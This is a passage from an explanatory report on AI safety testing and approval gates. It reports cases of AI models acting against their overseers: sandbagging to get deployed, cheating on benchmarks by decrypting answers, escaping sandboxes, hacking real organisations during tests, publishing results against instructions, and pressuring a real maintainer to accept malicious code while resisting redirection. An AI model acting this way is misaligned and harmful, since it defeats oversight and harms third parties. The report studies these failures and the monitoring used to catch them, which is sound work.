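The release notes don't mention an opt-in alpha test, though OpenAI promised one only for some launches. They do record a quicker response to a different fault. In June 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The tests before release had missed the problem, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for a public outcry to find it.

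Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use had risen with HH, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that a product has become more helpful.

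### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The model still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). Several lawsuits had been filed over it by then, most of which concern more than the four days in April.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed a wrongful-death suit that August. Adam had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) presents the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

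Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom died by suicide. According to a summary on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

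A woman who sued in April 2026 alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* dates some of the events to July 2025, well after OpenAI returned to the earlier version. If her account is accurate, the rollback did not remove the danger.

These are allegations, and a link between a conversation and a later death or crime is hard to prove. But the cases could bring internal messages and approval records into evidence. These might show whether the people who approved the April update knew that colleagues were worried about sycophancy, or had heard only that the model felt slightly off.

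## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, but one failure can't show how often tests before release give misleading results. A developer can measure this by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, then counting the same misbehaviour in real conversations after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, made this comparison for several of the company's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

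### Replaying real conversations

Like red-teaming, tests with deliberately difficult prompts don't show how often ordinary users will see a model fail. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on difficult prompts about hate, 5.7% of the replies broke the company's rules. A grader found hateful content in 0.039% of replies in real use.

Deployment simulation starts from a random sample of recent real conversations. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a train time, got an answer from GPT-5.2, and then asked for the cheapest fare. The researchers keep the conversation up to the question about fares, remove GPT-5.2's reply to that question, and have the candidate model write a new one. Another model then checks each new reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours. If it finds harassment in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast rate after release is 20 per 100,000. A separate automated audit looks for misbehaviour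 that isn't on the list.

After the release, the same grader checks a random sample of the new model's real replies. Using one grader for both samples makes the two rates comparable, but comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader caught only half of the harassment in each sample, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly, and both would be half the true rate.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message was a reaction to what the old model wrote. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But every earlier reply comes from the old model, so the method could miss behaviour that the new model develops over dozens of its own replies.

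### The models, users and behaviours in the study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, such as a retailer's support assistant.

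Of the 20 behaviours on the list, 11 concern content that OpenAI prohibits or answers that could harm a vulnerable user, such as hate, help with self-harm, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy isn't on the list, so catching the flattery in an update like the one in April 2025 would have depended on the open-ended audit.

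The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before the release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised forecast on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5 times for forecasts of the tracked behaviours, pooled across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study calculates each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, an error of 1.5 times means the forecast was either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

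This is good accuracy for behaviours that can differ in frequency by a factor of 100, but a much simpler method does about as well. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5 times, based on the rates that Williams and colleagues published. Many of the rates barely changed between the two models.

A forecast is more useful when something does change, so the researchers checked whether each method had predicted the direction of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses that set in its published safety results and launch decisions.

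Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. They cover nine categories of prohibited content across three updates (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4). With small changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. This comparison leaves out the other 11 behaviours, including emotional reliance and responses to delusions, because the difficult prompts don't test for them. Across all 20 behaviours, simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

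Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were in one category, extremism. No version gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change, but the rate of unsafe answers in real use rose, fell and rose again. Without these three cases, the difficult prompts were right in 7 cases out of 10 and simulation in 9. Simulation's advantage is plausible, because a test that every version passes can't detect a change, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases.

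The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Actual rate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
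| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method did best in the first row. The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in false claims about tools with GPT-5.4. Anyone who assumed that the model would behave like its predecessor would have missed this rise.

The row on emotional reliance is much more worrying. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to take this harm more seriously before a release, and by this study's measure it became about 2.5 times as common with GPT-5.4. The forecast did not predict this increase. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

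An approval gate has to allow for errors like these. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 30 hateful replies per 100,000. GPT-5.4 would have passed with its forecast of 25.1, then exceeded the limit in use. A team that wants to keep the real rate below 30 could require a forecast below 15, which would allow for a twofold error but not a 21-fold one.

### Where simpler methods did as well or better

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates would. The results didn't support it. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

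The score depends on how probable each forecast made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K cases in N replies, it is

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. Errors on common behaviours matter most under this rule. Simulation lost about as much on invented facts as it gained on false claims about tools, and its large error on disguised calculations put it behind. An earlier version of the analysis had favoured simulation, but it contained a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

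Simulation did better against the difficult prompts, giving more accurate estimates for six of the nine categories. The p-value was 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 5% of the time. But the researchers had corrected another mistake after they saw the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation. The forecasts they registered before the release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

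Simulation was mainly a better predictor than the previous model's rate when behaviour changed. It came closer to the rate after release in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A team can't use this to choose a method, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change. It could, however, read the simulated replies whenever the two estimates disagree.

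To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from the period when it was in use. The users and questions now matched those in the real conversations, so any large differences in the replies had to come from the simulation. Most of the biggest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since dealt with that problem, but the study's forecasts include its effects.

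Changes among users added smaller errors. Rates also varied while a model was in service, often by more than they differed between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Even an accurate forecast can therefore go out of date within weeks. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would help.

A larger change in what the system can do would be harder to test. If the retailer wanted to let its assistant issue refunds, it could replay last month's support chats with simulated payments. But those customers knew that only staff could pay them, so their messages wouldn't show what fraudsters will try once the assistant can issue refunds.

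### A fault nobody was looking for

The last row of the table concerns a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The fault was new with that model, so no earlier list of misbehaviours included it. Williams and colleagues say their automated audit would have found it in a simulated deployment before the release.

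The audit can find a fault that is absent from the old conversations, because the candidate produces the fault when it writes its own reply. But calculator hacking was common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They call the result encouraging but limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assume that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. At a rate of 0.003%, they would expect about 20 cases in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten would be only about 0.5%.

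OpenAI says deployment simulation can't practically measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. The old conversations it uses also can't show how attackers will adapt to the new model. The company therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests of severe harms.

### Can outsiders use the method?

The study relied on private conversations that only OpenAI has, so outsiders can't repeat it in the same form. As a public substitute, the researchers tried WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publish their chats.

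Three of OpenAI's models each wrote new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to judge which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could use such a test to notice that one kind of failure is much more common than another, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

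*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Even when tested on conversations two or three years old, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it had in real use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the raw errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

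Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader had used to recognise dishonesty. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, probably because the final answer alone often doesn't show that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes situations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

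One explanation is that ordinary chats can reveal how a model will behave in a crisis. Sheahan and Carroll offer another, that Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on everyday faults such as poor refusals and false statements. They can't tell which is right. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have scored other OpenAI models too highly, though using the older o3 model as judge hardly changed the ranking.

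### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may use them hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. To make the simulated results realistic, they gave the second model the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some services.

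A version of GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. A stronger judge might still find differences, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools.

The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were close to its real ones. The researchers also used GPT-5.4's tasks to forecast that GPT-5.5 would behave worse in most categories, but they did not report how often GPT-5.5 later misbehaved when employees used it. The experiment shows that tools can be simulated convincingly, but not yet that forecasts for a new agent are accurate.

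### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even when the questions are well chosen. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people doing homework or trying out the model's abilities.

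A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 remarked in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, compared with between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. Trivial details, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py", were often enough to give a test away.

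Models have sometimes behaved differently when they recognised a test. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing a test, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. Such a test would make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also suggested that earlier models might have recognised invented scenarios and played along, in which case a bad result could exaggerate the danger. Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly has since said that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real, according to the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026).

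A model can also recognise a test and misbehave anyway. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems, tested Meta's model Muse Spark. In its reasoning, the model mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but it still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose so that its developer would deploy it.

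Recognising a test of ability can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. The size and direction of the error therefore have to be measured, and Anthropic's report on its newest model has been criticised on this point.

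### What the 43% figure means

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its system card, the document that reports the model's test results, gives a rate of evaluation awareness of 43% in an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the definition behind these figures. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The rate is the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, which means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this awareness shaped "a substantive choice".

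The 43% figure comes from an audit, so it doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary conversations. The model may also have noticed the test in more than 43% of the audit transcripts. A transcript in which it noticed but did nothing as a result would score 5 or less, so it wouldn't count towards the 43%. The score also doesn't show whether noticing made the model's choice better or worse.

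cheema makes two criticisms. The wording is confusing and the results are incomplete, so readers can't tell how common evaluation awareness was. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The second criticism is more serious for anyone deciding on a release. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misbehaviour in 20, or 2%, and finds that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 430, or 43%. If all 20 cases were among the other 570 transcripts, the rate there would be 3.5%, and the overall rate of 2% would be too reassuring. The rate in those 570 would instead be zero if all 20 cases were among the 430. The 43% figure is consistent with both possibilities, so it can't show which is true.

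Even a full breakdown wouldn't show whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios are the easiest to recognise and also differ from the rest in other ways. Measuring the effect requires a causal experiment, such as running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and Fable took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it only fell from 57% to 53%.

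If the result held generally, obvious tests could understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But it comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from a suspicion it forms by itself. In some runs without the extra line, the model may have suspected a test anyway.

Anthropic acknowledges that its new models' suspicion that they are being tested makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and tests by outsiders. In its 2026 Risk Report, it adds that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according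 to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, low measured awareness of tests is only partly reassuring.

Replaying real conversations avoids many of the usual clues that a model is being tested. In the OpenAI study, it brought the model's awareness of being tested close to the level in real use, though that result is for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. Testing how a model behaves when it could steal a password still requires an invented situation, because ordinary chats seldom present a real opportunity to steal one.

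### The same model under different instructions

How often a model does something in a test can be a poor predictor of how often it will do so under different instructions. Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives Claude routine computer tasks inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Each sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something useful for the task is outside it. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules.

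The models and weaknesses were the same in both conditions, so neither figure is the model's general rate of leaving a sandbox. The size of the effect also depends on the model. With the same rules in its prompt, the older Claude Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in almost a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

Anthropic also chose prompts meant to elicit this behaviour, for example by stressing urgency or asking for a thorough search. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic says the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. A company that builds an agent on another company's model can't treat either 2% or 32% as a forecast, because its agent will have different instructions.

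### From test scores to recorded incidents

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with a grader's count of bad replies. Most bad replies harm nobody, but a single one can contribute to a death. Neither the OpenAI study nor its WildChat extension compares scores with recorded incidents, so neither shows whether models with better scores cause fewer frauds, injuries or break-ins.

Comparing models by their incidents after release requires knowing how much people use each one. Suppose that model A has 40 recorded incidents in 400 million conversations and model B has 10 in 20 million. B has fewer incidents, but its rate is five times as high. Outsiders who don't know the number of conversations could easily rank the two the wrong way round.

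Incident records are uneven. Journalists cover a famous chatbot more than a shop's AI assistant, and a user who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with later harm. Developers often change a system after an incident, so its original test scores no longer describe the version in use.

Approval gates also make it harder to measure how well tests predict behaviour. If the gates work, the models with the worst scores are never released, so researchers can compare only those that passed. Among these, scores may have little connection with incidents even if the tests kept the most dangerous models out. One way round this would be to compare successive versions of the same product, using scores from before each release and incident rates from after it. Outsiders could supply some of the scores, as the WildChat experiments show, but they would need developers to share usage figures and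 incident reports for every version.

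## Why do some developers now review models before internal use and training?

Forecasts of how a model will behave after release don't help if it does harm before then. A developer that requires approval only before public release assumes that the model's mistakes will stay inside the company until then.

The assumption was reasonable for early chatbots, which could only write text for the employees testing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still largely followed it in 2025, requiring safeguards for a model with High capability only before release. But an agent can act on other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the risk to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

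Adler's comparison comes from Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which describes several other dangers of unreleased models. An employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or an outsider could steal it. A model that helps write its developer's code could also sabotage the experiments used to build its successor, perhaps by hiding an inconvenient result.

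Anthropic claims in its August 2026 Risk Report that catastrophic harm from certain forms of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from external use. This is plausible because staff may let a model change the company's own code, which customers can't do.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face on its own during a test. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Hugging Face had reported an intrusion about a week earlier and suspected an AI agent was responsible. Transformer identifies the models involved as versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. It reported at the time that they were cheating on a test of hacking ability whose answers were on Hugging Face's systems.

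OpenAI said it had reduced the safeguards because the test was supposed to run in an isolated environment. Nobody was monitoring the work either, so safety depended almost entirely on the isolation. OpenAI has since concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The day before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed a different failure. An unreleased model had posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and let staff use it again. Transformer notes that the company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. A review at public release would have prevented neither incident, because both happened before release.

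### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tested the hacking abilities of several developers' models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. It had found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data on another machine in a fictional scenario and tell the model to break in and retrieve it.

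On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing that had given the model internet access, and Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Associated Press reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*.

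Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. He told an event in London that a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls wrongly configured for those tests. He said the models had not subverted any safeguards and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day. Bloomberg, which reported his remarks, lists OpenAI among the affected developers and says he has disclosed few technical details. Outsiders therefore have little basis for checking his explanation.

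Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs. That rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack a real system when isolation fails, because isolation may have worked in most of the runs. If only 300 runs had allowed internet access, for example, the rate among those runs would have been one in 100.

### Incidents during training and other internal work

Some incidents happened in the developers' own work and were not caused by Irregular's mistake. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access through a network configuration fault. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

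OpenAI was also reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. On 24 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public portal for health statistics on 18 June, and that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

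In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model on public sale since October 2025, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

Haiku had already gone through Anthropic's release process, so a rule that covered only unreleased models would not have applied to this incident. Letting a model submit forms on real websites is a new use, and the company needs to review it even if the model has already been released.

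### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

OpenAI began changing its internal procedures in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later provided a more limited way to execute code and reviewed individual workloads before letting them resume.

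OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* argues that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI said Hugging Face was not the only reason for its changes, and that it was also concerned about Astra's hacking ability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

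On 18 November, OpenAI described separate safety reviews for research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a review before it advances to the next stage. The table shows how the model's access and the main protections change between stages.

| Stage | What the model may reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Several layers of isolation and restricted permissions |
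| Internal use | The wider internet, staff messages on Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment tests, system safeguards and close monitoring |
| External release | Customers and the systems they connect | Protections against misuse and misalignment at scale |

The review before internal use matters because the model then gains much more access. An agent that can read staff messages could send confidential information to the wrong place, and an agent that couldn't reach the internet during training may now be able to. Good behaviour in the sandbox is therefore only partial evidence of how the model will behave with that access.

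Monitoring is also too slow to replace a review. In August, OpenAI described rules under which it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a likely breach of a critical boundary is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. If the August time limits still apply, a model could keep acting for about an hour before anyone gives that instruction.

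Help Net Security reports that the stricter controls required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. They can also delay safety research that depends on running new models, so OpenAI prioritized moving that research into secure environments.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents during frontier training and said these should ideally be full safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases.

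A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet. At the start of a run, a developer can test only earlier or smaller models, and must argue that its isolation and monitoring will still work if the new model behaves worse than those. In August, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence before going ahead with its largest planned run.

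The evidence can also go out of date during a training run. Suppose a developer tests a model a quarter of the way through training, and it fails to escape from a sandbox in 200 independent attempts. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1.5%, but this applies only to that version of the model and those kinds of attempt. By the end of training, the model may succeed much more often. The developer therefore needs to state in the safety case when it will repeat the tests and which results would stop the run.

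OpenAI admits that its safety cases may not be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. It calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments by outside evaluators will also focus on training and internal use.

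### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, in addition to hardening its test environments and suspending many evaluations with internet access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports the company's position that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risk. This matters more now that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have told the news site Axios that some new models may never reach the public. If the main review happened only before release, a company's staff could keep using a model it considered too dangerous to sell without the model ever passing that review.

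Anthropic will also extend the delay to its next training run beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company restricted internal use of one model while testing continued. According to Mathur, before Anthropic adopts a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether staff can monitor the resulting model.

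When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training before using it in research to make later models more capable, so that people have time to study it first. Models that Anthropic has found safe to use internally can still help with safety and security research during those two weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

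In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would go further. It would require developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step. It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors. Anthropic's own trial period is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum.

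Required assessments could become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of these reports but doubts anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

Existing state laws don't solve this problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the state doesn't publish the reports, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe. According to Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not have counted as a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois.

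### Configuration errors or evidence about the models?

Lahav attributes the incidents in Irregular's tests to a simple mistake. Some cybersecurity experts told Bloomberg that properly configured guardrails might have prevented some of the breaches. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI for its incidents. The state's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

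The capture-the-flag incidents fit Lahav's explanation fairly well. The testers had told the models to break into machines in a fictional scenario, so a model that attacked a real machine may have treated the attack as part of its instructions. Anthropic's Siren experiment also suggests that clear rules help, since recent models rarely left the sandbox when the system prompt described its limits.

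But some of the incidents are hard to explain by configuration alone. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's review found that, with the attack under way, the model was very hard to divert, even by telling it that it had gone wrong and that real people were involved. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions, according to the Associated Press.

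A faulty test environment can explain how a model reached a real person, but not why it continued after learning that the person was real. The OpenAI model that published its benchmark results also disobeyed an explicit instruction. These cases are better evidence of a problem with the models' behaviour than the capture-the-flag incidents are, though a few incidents can't show how common the problem is.

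If configuration is the main problem, the most useful check comes before each test or training run, even if the model is familiar. Someone who didn't build the environment should check that nothing inside it can reach real systems. Software should block the run until the check has passed, because people under time pressure may skip it. The rule has to cover contractors too. The retailer needs a similar check before it tests automatic refunds, because an assistant accidentally connected to the live payment system could pay out real money.

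If the models' behaviour is the problem, a secure test environment prevents harm only during testing, because the same model may later get access to real systems as part of its ordinary work. The developer therefore needs to test its behaviour before granting that access, and repeat the tests as training makes the model more capable. A model that keeps attacking after being told to stop should fail the review even if the sandbox contained every attempt.

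The evidence supports checking the environment first and then the model's behaviour, because testing behaviour requires running the model. However, Lahav and the AI Security Institute argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, which complete isolation rules out. A developer could first require a model to respect its limits in isolated tests, then approve a small live test that staff watch and can stop immediately.

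## Do approval gates prevent failures?

An approval gate prevents a failure if it stops or changes a release that would otherwise have caused harm. Developers have stopped and changed releases because of safety tests, so gates can affect what reaches users. It is much harder to establish how much harm they have prevented.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

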